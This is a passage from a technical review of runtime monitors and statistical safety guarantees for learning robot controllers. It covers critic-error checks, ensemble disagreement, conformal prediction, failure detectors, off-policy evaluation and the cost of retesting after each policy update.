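The schedule visits six pairs in a fixed cycle, so the agent needs about 61 steps. Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho report 62, which results from rounding up only at the end; rounding 10.2 up to 11 first would give 66. In their simulation, all changes were below the tolerance after about 30 steps, so the estimate was safe but about twice as long as necessary. With a deadline of ten nights, or 60 steps, the monitor would have reported a violation although learning needed only about five nights.

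One reason for the gap is the assumed first change of 6. An agent that starts with all values at 0 can change none of them by more than 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 in its first update, which reduces the estimate to 49 steps. The estimate is also sensitive to other assumptions:

| Case | Rounds of updates | Steps between visits to the rarest pair | Steps needed | Nights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published example | 10.2 | 6 | 61 | 10 |
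| First change of at most 2.25 | 8.1 | 6 | 49 | 8 |
| Random exploration | 10.2 | 54 | 550 | 92 |
| Schedule with 10% random deviations | 10.2 | 2,400 | 24,400 | 4,070 |
| Discount factor of 0.99 | 1,156 | 6 | 6,930 | 1,156 |

In the fourth case, the agent follows the schedule 90% of the time and chooses each of the other two areas 5% of the time. The rarest pair needs two deviations in a row, which happens once in 400 nights. Because such a pair hardly affects the policy's value, the monitor may ignore pairs whose share of steps is below a cut-off ω. With ω = 0.001, the estimate falls from about 4,070 nights to 226, so the choice of ω can determine the monitor's verdict.

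The printed formula includes every pair whose share is at least ω, but the condition should be "greater than ω". The paper recommends ω = 0 as a cautious choice that keeps the estimate finite, yet at that value the printed condition includes pairs that never occur. The fixed schedule never visits 48 of the 54 pairs, so the formula would divide by zero and give an infinite time. The published result of 62 steps makes sense only if the monitor leaves these pairs out. The discount factor γ is also easy to confuse with the decay factor γ̂, which belongs in the logarithm. Using γ there would give 42 steps in the example instead of 62.

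If only the rewards change, the monitor can use the same formula with the new limits on the reward. If the transition probabilities change, it first has to estimate those probabilities again. Until then, it can use only the worst case, M_u/ω, which for ω = 0.01 is about 1,020 steps, or 170 nights.

The assumption of fixed rewards hardly fits the example, since the severity of crimes varies from night to night. With a learning rate of 0.75, a reward that is 1 higher than expected shifts the estimate by 0.75, which is 15 times the tolerance. The changes would keep exceeding the tolerance however long the agent learned. Small changes also do not always mean small errors. A change of 0.05 leaves an error of at most 0.05/(1 − γ̂). This bound is 0.13 with γ̂ = 0.625, but 6.7 with γ = 0.99 and the same learning rate.

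### Obstacles on a physical machine

A vehicle's distance and speed vary continuously, so engineers have to divide them into discrete states. They could divide 5 m of distance into steps of 10 cm, speeds up to 2 m/s into steps of 0.1 m/s, and the commands into five levels. This gives 5,000 state-action pairs, and an hour of driving at ten decisions a second would include each pair about seven times on average. A legged robot with 30 measured quantities, each divided into ten levels, would have 10³⁰ states, too many for any trace to cover.

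As with the proofs for Q-learning, the requirement to try every action in every state conflicts with a safety monitor that always blocks some actions. The verdict on the quality of learning then remains "unverified" forever. Engineers could limit the requirement to actions the policy takes. This is consistent with the formulas of Mannor and colleagues, in which actions the policy never chooses have no weight. The distance to the optimal policy would then have to be measured against the best policy that uses only permitted actions.

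The monitor also needs access to the policy, which is a function inside the agent that sensors can't record. Engineers can reconstruct it from the observed actions, but this adds another source of error. The calculation starts from scratch each time, so the monitor has to store all past transitions. As a machine's brakes wear, the oldest transitions may no longer describe how they behave, and counting them makes the estimates look more certain than they are.

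Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho did not test their monitors on hardware. They planned to build them into a tool for autonomous robots and extend them to neural networks. Their formulas do not cover the continuous states and actions that these networks handle. Van Wesel and Goodloe also proposed checks on the quality of learning, but these do not use the algorithm's inner structure. Engineers have to look for other signals to monitor the agents that learn on real robots today.

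### Comparing the critic with what happened

A neural critic predicts the return, which is the discounted sum of future rewards, and a monitor can later compare this prediction with the observed return. Suppose the critic predicts 0.90 when the vehicle is 1.5 m from the wall. The next 12 decisions each incur a penalty of 0.01, and then the vehicle receives its bonus of 1 for standing still. After discounting, the bonus is worth 0.886 and the penalties total 0.114, so the observed return is 0.77 and the critic's prediction was about 0.13, or 16%, too high.

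*Adaptively Calibrated Critic Estimates for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a version of this measurement that a monitor could use. The researchers record the critic's prediction when the agent visits a state, before the critic has trained on the result. At the end of the episode, they divide the size of the error by the size of the return, and every 1,000 steps they average the last 1,000 results. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) keeps the sign of the error, so the average shows whether the critic overrates actions in general. Overrating is the first sign of the downward spiral that As and colleagues described.

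A signed average can hide errors that cancel out. If the critic is 0.3 too high far from the wall and 0.3 too low close to it, the average may be zero. *Smart Sampling* (2024) therefore reports both the mean and the standard deviation of the critic's relative error. These figures resemble the relative bias and standard deviation that Mannor and colleagues use to estimate how uncertain a value is because data are scarce, but they measure how far a network's predictions were from the observed returns.

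A monitor has to compare the critic's predictions with observed returns. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) shows that, in language model training, a critic can look accurate merely because its target contains its own earlier prediction. The critic soon explained nearly all the variation in such a target, while training remained unstable. The usual target r + γV(s′) has the same weakness on a robot, so a small training error does not mean that the critic predicts the robot's actual returns accurately.

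Observed returns arrive late, however. With γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a reward's weight takes 46 seconds to fall below 1%. If the policy changes within that time, the return no longer measures the policy the critic was evaluating. Exploratory actions also affect the return. An override is worse, because from then on part of the return reflects the backup controller. A monitor should at least mark trials with overrides, since a successful override can make a wrong prediction look right.

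Returns are also noisy, and consecutive readings are largely redundant. If the error varies between trials with a standard deviation of 0.3, 25 trials determine its average only to within about 0.12 at 95% confidence, although they may contain 1,000 decisions. Relative errors are unreliable when the return is close to zero, as it can be for the vehicle when penalties and bonuses balance, so an absolute limit works better in that case.

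A critic can be accurate even when the policy is bad. If the vehicle never moves and receives a reward of −0.01 at every step forever, its return is −1, and the critic will soon predict this perfectly. A monitor that checks the critic's error therefore also needs to check performance on the task, such as the share of trials in which the vehicle stops close to the wall.

### Disagreement and coverage

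Engineers can measure the critic's error only for actions that the machine has taken. To judge an action in advance, they can train several critics with different starting weights and compare their predictions. Suppose five critics' predictions for gentle braking are 0.62, 0.70, 0.66, 0.71 and 0.61, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. For full acceleration in the same place, the predictions are 0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 1.1 and 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.39. The averages are similar, at 0.66 and 0.60, but a monitor with a standard deviation limit of 0.2 would flag full acceleration as unfamiliar.

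Disagreement between critics can already be measured on some robots. *Optimal Transport Q-Learning for Flow Policy Steering and Acceleration* (2026) used several critics in all its experiments on a real KUKA industrial arm, though for learning rather than monitoring. Wide disagreement means that at least some of the critics must be wrong, but critics that agree may all share an error. They usually learn from the same replay buffer and often from similar targets, so a faulty reward sensor would bias them all in the same way.

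Data coverage addresses the cause of the uncertainty more directly. For continuous states, a monitor can replace the count of visits with a score that measures how well past data cover a new situation. Steier suggests ridge leverage scores, among others. If x is a list of numbers that describes a state and action, and x₁ to x_N are the descriptions of past ones, the score is

xᵀ (λI + x₁x₁ᵀ + … + x_N x_Nᵀ)⁻¹ x,

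where λ is a small positive constant. When each state-action pair has its own entry in x, the score is simply 1/(λ + number of visits). With λ = 1, it falls from 1 for a new pair to 0.01 after 99 visits. In continuous spaces, visits to similar situations also reduce the score.

Steier proposes a gate that permits a new policy only if past data adequately cover the states it will visit. The result depends on the state description x. If x omits whether the floor is wet, a thousand trials on a dry floor make a wet one look familiar. Steier also warns that guarantees designed for known features can create false confidence when applied to features a neural network has learned. Good coverage is necessary for learning, but it does not show that the agent has used the data well.

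### From warnings to verdicts

The closest successor to the monitors of Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho for neural networks is RLExplorer, which Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2024) present in *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer*. It reads the agent's training data while the program runs and prints a warning when a signal crosses a threshold. The checks include the following:

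- The network's outputs on a fixed set of states change too much between two updates. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares probability distributions, and the limit is 0.1.
- The predictions remain uncertain. RLExplorer switches off random parts of the network and warns if the outputs vary with an average standard deviation above 0.5.
- The agent repeats the same action more than ten times in an episode.
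- The targets for the critic differ from those that the correct formula would give.

The last check would find the kind of programming error that a data-quality monitor misses. Bouchoucha and colleagues tested RLExplorer on 11 faulty programs from Stack Overflow. It correctly diagnosed 10 of 12 faults and added 16% to the running time. In a separate study, 15 developers found 3.6 times as many faults with the tool as by hand.

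All these programs learned simulated tasks, and nine of them learned to balance a pole on a cart. The researchers set the default thresholds by trial and error, and they could not measure how often the tool raises a false alarm. Several checks apply only to the first or last 20% of episodes, and those for the last 20% cannot be used on an agent that keeps learning in service, because its training has no set end. RLExplorer only warns of faults, so if it prints no warning, learning may be going well or there may be a fault that it does not check for.

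Researchers have developed related monitors for other purposes. *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds that faults in the reinforcement learning of language models leave recognisable traces in the training signals, including when the reward rises although training is going badly. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) presents a monitor that checks a learned safety function against observed motion and stops a robot arm when the evidence against the function is strong enough. Evaluating the function took only 0.42 milliseconds per step, and the monitor raised no alarm on any fault-free run. The monitor gives clear verdicts, but the function it checks concerns safety rather than progress on the task.

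No published work appears to turn critic error, disagreement or coverage into properties with verdicts and test them on a robot that learns with neural networks. Engineers could write such a property themselves, since the signals already exist. For the vehicle, the property might require the critic's average error to lie between −0.1 and 0.1. The monitor would calculate a 95% interval for the average, using one value per trial. The property is satisfied if the whole interval lies inside the limits and violated if the whole interval lies outside them. If the interval crosses a limit, the verdict is "unverified". With the earlier standard deviation of 0.3 and an average of 0.03, 25 trials give an interval from −0.09 to 0.15, so the verdict is "unverified". After 100 trials, the interval runs from −0.03 to 0.09, and the property is satisfied.

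This calculation assumes that the critic and policy stay the same for all 100 trials. If the robot updates both after every trial, the result describes an average over many versions, and the latest may be worse. The interval is also too narrow if the monitor repeats the check after every trial, because each check is another chance to be wrong.

Users of such a monitor would first have to measure how often its verdicts are wrong, which requires knowing how good the learned policy really is. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) constructs simulated tasks together with their optimal policy and value function, and withholds the solution until the evaluation. A researcher could let an agent learn such a task, record the monitor's verdicts and compare them with the agent's exact distance to the optimum. The right thresholds for a particular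 robot would still depend on its noise and wear.

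## Statistical guarantees when the policy keeps changing

The verdict on the critic after 100 trials assumed that the policy stayed the same throughout, and safety guarantees calculated from past runs usually depend on a similar assumption. A monitor can use past runs to predict, while the vehicle is still moving, whether the current run will fail. Engineers can also use them to decide whether an updated policy may run on the machine.

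### Conformal prediction with nine runs

Suppose a program predicts, when the vehicle is 1.5 m from the wall, how large the gap will be when it stops. The program may be a neural network that nobody can analyse. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns its past errors into a bound on the next one:

1. Choose a score for the error. Here it is the predicted gap minus the actual gap, so a positive score means that the prediction was too optimistic.
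2. Calculate the score for k calibration runs, which must be separate from the runs that trained the program, and sort the results. Nine runs might give −4, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 cm.
3. Choose an error probability δ and calculate p = (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. For δ = 20%, p = 10 × 0.8 = 8.
4. Take the pth smallest score as the bound C, here 5 cm.

With a probability of at least 80%, the vehicle will stop at most 5 cm closer to the wall than predicted. The method requires the ten scores, nine old and one new, to be exchangeable, meaning every ordering is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the ten ranks, and it exceeds the eighth-smallest old score only if it ranks ninth or tenth. The guarantee holds for any predictor, but a poor one produces a large C.

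Nine runs cannot support a 95% guarantee, because the bound would have to be the tenth-smallest score and there are only nine. A 95% guarantee takes at least 19 runs, and a 99.9% guarantee takes at least 999. The guaranteed probability is an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected, so an individual set can do worse. About 7% of nine-run sets would give a bound that holds in fewer than 60% of later runs.

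*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to temporal properties. The score is the predicted robustness of the whole trace minus its actual robustness. If the predicted robustness exceeds C, the monitor clears the run, meaning it reports that the property will hold. At most a share δ of all runs can be cleared and still violate the property, but the share among cleared runs can be higher. If δ is 5% and the monitor clears half of all runs, up to 10% of the cleared runs may violate the property. The method does not limit false alarms, since a run that the monitor does not clear may still satisfy the property.

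For a simulated F-16, the property was an altitude of at least 750 m for the next two seconds. With 5,680 calibration runs and δ = 5%, the error stayed within C in 96 of 100 test flights, and no cleared flight violated the property. For a simulated car that had to stay in its lane, with 200 calibration runs per controller, the error stayed within C in 95 of 100 test runs for each of the two controllers. One cleared run left the permitted range.

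A second version of the monitor bounds the error at every future time step, so it can show which part of a requirement is at risk. But it divides δ among the steps, which leaves 0.025% for each of the F-16's 200 steps and requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. Lindemann and colleagues did not use this version for the car because they had too few runs.

### Detectors that limit false alarms

Engineers can rarely define failure with a simple formula for a robot arm that folds towels or inserts plugs. *SAFE* (2025) describes a failure detector trained on runs that people have labelled as successes or failures. It works with vision-language-action models, such as the network that Yang and colleagues tuned to plug in a charger. The detector is a second, very small network that takes the larger model's internal signals as input and calculates a failure score at each step.

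The alarm threshold varies during a run, and conformal prediction sets it using only successful runs. If a new successful run is exchangeable with those, its score stays below the threshold throughout the run with probability at least 1 − α. The guarantee therefore limits the false alarm rate on successful runs to α. It does not limit missed failures, so even a detector that never raised an alarm would meet it. If 900 of 1,000 runs succeed and α is 5%, the detector should raise at most about 45 false alarms, but it could catch all 100 failures or none.

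Experiments are needed to measure how many failures such a detector catches. On simulated tasks that it had not trained on, it scored a failed run higher than a successful one in 78% of comparisons on average, compared with 74% for the best alternative and 50% for guessing. It also ranked highest on a real Franka arm, in a test of 13 tasks with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. The researchers calibrated the threshold on familiar tasks and applied it to new ones, so exchangeability was doubtful even with a frozen policy. Zhou and colleagues cite visual predictors that can also bound missed failures for defined outcomes. However, calibrating for missed failures requires failed runs, which for the vehicle are collisions.

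*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) presents Sentinel, which combines two detectors. Many policies plan several actions ahead, carry out the first few and then plan again. The first detector compares the overlapping parts of consecutive plans and treats large differences as a sign of erratic behaviour. The second uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to check whether the robot is making progress. Only the second would catch a robot that stands still with perfectly consistent plans.

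In *SAFE*'s experiments on new tasks, the consistency check scored 85% with one policy, the best of all methods, but 48% with another, no better than guessing. The comparison used ten sampled plans per step instead of the original 256. Sampling even ten plans made the policies 1.5 to 2.2 times slower, while the small network added less than a millisecond.

Later detectors keep the same kind of calibration. *FailureSpot* (2026) sets its threshold from successful runs on familiar tasks. *SAFECAST* (2026) deals with conditions that change after calibration, but keeps the policy frozen.

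### Testing a new policy on old data

Engineers also want to judge an updated policy before it runs. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh propose a method in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015). The user chooses a minimum expected return and an error probability δ, and the probability that the algorithm proposes a policy with an expected return below that minimum is at most δ. The method relies on the kind of estimate in their *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), which calculates a lower bound on a policy's return from data that other policies collected.

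The calculation gives each old trial a weight, the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. Suppose the vehicle makes only one choice, between braking early and braking late:

| | Early braking | Late braking |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with the old policy | 80 | 20 |
| Return per trial | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Probability under the old policy | 80% | 20% |
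| Probability under the new policy | 40% | 60% |
| Weight | 0.5 | 3 |
| Weighted return | 0.3 | 2.4 |

The average weighted return is (80 × 0.3 + 20 × 2.4)/100 = 0.72, while the old policy earned 0.64. But the weighted returns have a standard deviation of 0.84, so with a normal approximation, the lower 95% bound on the new policy's average return is 0.72 − 1.645 × 0.84/√100 = 0.58. If the new policy has to earn at least 0.64, the engineers must reject it for now. With 400 trials in the same proportions, the bound rises to 0.65, and they can accept it.

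A real trial contains many decisions, and its weight is the product of all their ratios. Over 40 recorded actions, the weight is about 45 if the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to take each action, and about 0.015 if it is 10% less likely. A few trials then dominate the estimate, and the lower bound becomes useless unless the two policies are very similar. The old policy must also have chosen its actions at random, with known probabilities, and must sometimes have tried everything the new one might do. If a monitor overrides some actions, the calculation can use the actions the policy proposed as long as the monitor stays the same, because the monitor then counts as part of the machine.

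A bound on the average return does little to rule out rare accidents. If a collision reduces the return by 10, one collision in 1,000 trials lowers the average by only 0.01. Zhou and colleagues describe a later approach, the Seldonian framework, that tests specified constraints on behaviour and can output "no solution" when the evidence is insufficient. The machine can then keep its old policy while it collects more data.

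The error probability δ applies to a single update. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015) put the total error probability over k updates at no more than 2δ, which Thomas (2017) corrected to kδ in its errata. With δ = 5%, the corrected limit reaches 100% after 20 updates and guarantees nothing. If the tests were independent, the limit would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. However, the tests share training data, and Thomas leaves open whether the lower limit still holds.

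### What an update does to the calibration

The first policy update can invalidate a conformal prediction guarantee. Suppose the vehicle learns to brake later, and the program's predictions of its stopping gap become 4 cm more optimistic in every run. The nine scores would now be 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 13 cm. The old bound of 5 cm covers only five of them, so coverage falls from the nominal 80% to about 56%. The guarantee no longer holds because the old and new runs are not exchangeable, and the calculation does not detect this.

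A detector that reads the policy's internal signals is even more vulnerable to policy updates. An update can change those signals, and therefore the failure score, even if the arm moves exactly as before. Zhou and colleagues conclude that recalibration needs evidence from the updated system. Recalibrating a forecast at 95% takes 19 runs of 15 seconds each, or about five minutes, but the new policy operates without a valid threshold during those runs.

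Calibration can itself cause the policy change that invalidates it. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) studies controllers based on barrier functions, with a safety margin r added for errors in the physical model. In one example, a quantity x must not fall below zero. According to the model, a command u changes x at the rate u, but the real rate is −(1 + x)u, so positive commands make x fall. The calibration policy gives only negative commands, so x always rises, every run is safe, and the observed errors yield a margin r. The controller then uses this margin with the wrong model, and when x reaches zero it must give a command of at least r. That command pushes x below zero, and the model error at that moment is at least 2r, while the margin covers only r.

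### Guarantees that tolerate a limited change

Some methods keep their guarantee after a change, provided that engineers can limit its size. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, assume a known limit ε on the statistical distance between the old and new distributions of runs. One such distance is the total variation, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions assign to any event. To be right 95% of the time after a change of 2%, the bound has to be right 97% of the time before it. The number of calibration runs must be at least

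(1 − δ + ε) / (δ − ε).

| Allowed change ε | Calibration runs for a 95% guarantee |
|---|---|
| none | 19 |
| 2% | 33 |
| 4% | 99 |
| 4.9% | 999 |
| 5% or more | no number suffices |

Small physical changes can produce a large total variation. In one simulation, a robot arm picks up a box from a random position in a 20 cm by 20 cm square. Moving the square by 1 cm along both axes produces a total variation of almost 10% in the starting positions. If a deterministic vehicle brakes at 1.09 m instead of 1.10 m, the total variation is 100%, because no old run exactly matches a new one.

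Engineers also need to know ε. The researchers estimated it from 800 runs before the change and 800 after, and applied it to the distribution of prediction errors, which may change less than the distribution of the runs themselves. After a policy update, 800 new runs would take more than three hours at 15 seconds each, and engineers who had those runs could use them to recalibrate instead of estimating ε.

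An earlier paper from the same group as the barrier-function example, *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025), limits how far the commands change instead. A car must avoid a pedestrian whose path depends on how the car drives. After each round, the method calibrates a safety radius around the pedestrian's predicted path. Before the next policy runs, it adds

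β × (largest change in the car's commands),

where β bounds how strongly a change in the commands can alter the pedestrian's path. The guarantee then covers the new policy from its first run.

In simulation, with 1,000 runs per round, this kept the pedestrian within the radius at the target rate of 90%. When the researchers recalibrated after each update but left out the extra margin, the rate fell to nearly zero in the early rounds. In a second simulation, with one drone among five others and 200 runs per round, the radius shrank from 8 m to about 1 m in five updates. This simulation is weaker evidence for the value of the margin, because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions and even the methods without the margin had no collisions.

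In these simulations, policy updates came from changing the safety radius. A learning agent changes a whole network, and engineers would need a reliable β for the effect of that change on the machine. This effect is easy to calculate for a preplanned sequence of commands. If the vehicle's commanded acceleration changes by at most 0.1 m/s², its position differs by at most 20 cm after two seconds and at most 5 m after ten. The calculation is harder for a policy that reacts to the vehicle's position, because each deviation can alter the next command.

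Other methods don't require a limit on the change and instead adjust the threshold as errors occur. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) also passes the uncertainty to the policy, which can use it when choosing actions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues object that such adaptive methods give guarantees only on average over time. A monitor could be wrong ten trials in a row after an update and still meet its long-run error rate.

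### The price of starting again after every update

The safest response to an update would be to discard all earlier evidence and test the new policy from scratch. If each trial fails with probability p, the probability of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the result is close to

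3/n.

So 300 clean trials show a failure rate of at most about 1%.

When a policy keeps changing, a guarantee has to account for the risks of all its versions. By the union bound, the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, whether or not they are independent. Keeping the total below 5% over 100 updates, with the risk split equally, allows each update 0.05%. Showing that an update meets this limit takes 3/0.0005 = 6,000 trials without a failure, or 25 hours at 15 seconds a trial. All 100 updates would take 2,500 hours, more than three months of continuous running. By comparison, the walking robot of Mao and colleagues needed 300 seconds of learning before it could manage without its teacher.

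Even these figures are optimistic:

- They allow each version only one trial in service. If every version runs for 20 trials, the allowance per trial falls to 0.0025% and the number of test trials rises to 120,000.
- Each test has a 5% chance of passing a policy that just misses the limit. To be 95% confident in all 100 tests together, engineers need about 15,200 trials per update, or 63 hours.
- A policy that fails once in 2,000 trials, exactly at the limit, has only a 5% chance of getting through 6,000 trials without a failure. To pass with 90% probability, it may fail only once in about 57,000.
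- An agent that never stops learning has no last update, so the allowances must shrink for their sum to stay below 5%. If update number k receives 5%/(k(k + 1)), the hundredth alone needs about 600,000 trials.

Zhou and colleagues point out that physical risk also accumulates during rejected trials, recovery and resetting, and that this is separate from the risk of accepting a bad update. A strict test can make accepting a bad update less likely while increasing the physical risk of testing. They add that engineers who use test results to choose later updates need fresh evidence or a statistical correction, because when many candidates are tested, one can otherwise pass by chance.

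### Evidence about the machine

Some checks need no new trials after each update because they do not depend on how often the policy behaves well. The braking inequality needs no trials of the policy because it checks every action. Its main assumption is that the brakes deliver 2 m/s², which is a property of the vehicle, so evidence for it carries over when the policy changes. If 100 versions of the policy each run for 60 trials and brake fully at least once in each trial, all 6,000 trials count as evidence about the brakes. If the brakes deliver at least 2 m/s² every time, the share of weaker stops is below 0.05% at 95% confidence.

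The pooled evidence holds only while the brakes and the floor stay the same, and a later policy may brake at higher speeds or on a part of the floor that earlier versions never reached. Many failures, such as a towel slipping out of a gripper, also have no known equivalent of the braking inequality, so engineers still have to judge them by counting or with learned detectors. Knowledge of the system's structure can still reduce the amount of data needed. In their simulations, Skurka and colleagues found that monitors built on a learned model of the system were safer and more accurate than monitors that learned directly from the same amount of data.

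### Are successive policies similar enough?

Discarding all earlier trials after each update may seem excessive, because one update usually changes a policy only slightly. The smaller steps that made learning stable on As and colleagues' robots also keep successive policies close together. It would be strange if 6,000 clean trials gave no evidence about a policy that differs from the tested one by a fraction of a per cent.

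Test results from an old policy limit the failure rate of a similar new one only when "similar" has a precise meaning. If the total variation distance between the old and new runs is at most 1%, a failure rate of 0.05% can rise to 1.05%. The allowed change is 20 times the original risk, so the new limit depends almost entirely on that allowance rather than on the test results. Limiting the probability ratios works better. If no possible trial is more than twice as likely under the new policy as under the old one, the failure rate can at most double, to 0.1%. For a trial of 40 decisions, this holds if no action becomes more than about 1.7% more likely at any step, since 1.0175⁴⁰ is about 2. An agent that chooses between five braking levels could enforce such a limit. If the agent instead adds normally distributed noise to its preferred action, even a small shift in that preference makes some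 extreme actions many times more likely, so the agent would have to exclude them.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a method that uses data from a safe reference policy to determine how far a new, untested policy may depart from the reference while staying within a risk limit the user chooses. The experiments range from question answering to biomolecular engineering, so the method's value for physical robots remains to be shown.

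Similar performance is a poor substitute for such a limit. Zhou and colleagues cite simulations with changing conditions in which helping a policy retain old skills did not reliably keep it safe. They would reuse safety evidence only while its assumptions and statistical bounds still hold, and would check each policy update under both old and current conditions.

Even with a strict limit on the ratios, the guarantee weakens with each update. If each update can double the failure rate, ten updates can multiply it by 1,024, so a bound that started at 0.05% rises to 51%. Engineers can keep the bound useful by comparing each new policy with the last thoroughly tested one and collecting new clean trials once the ratio to that policy becomes too large.
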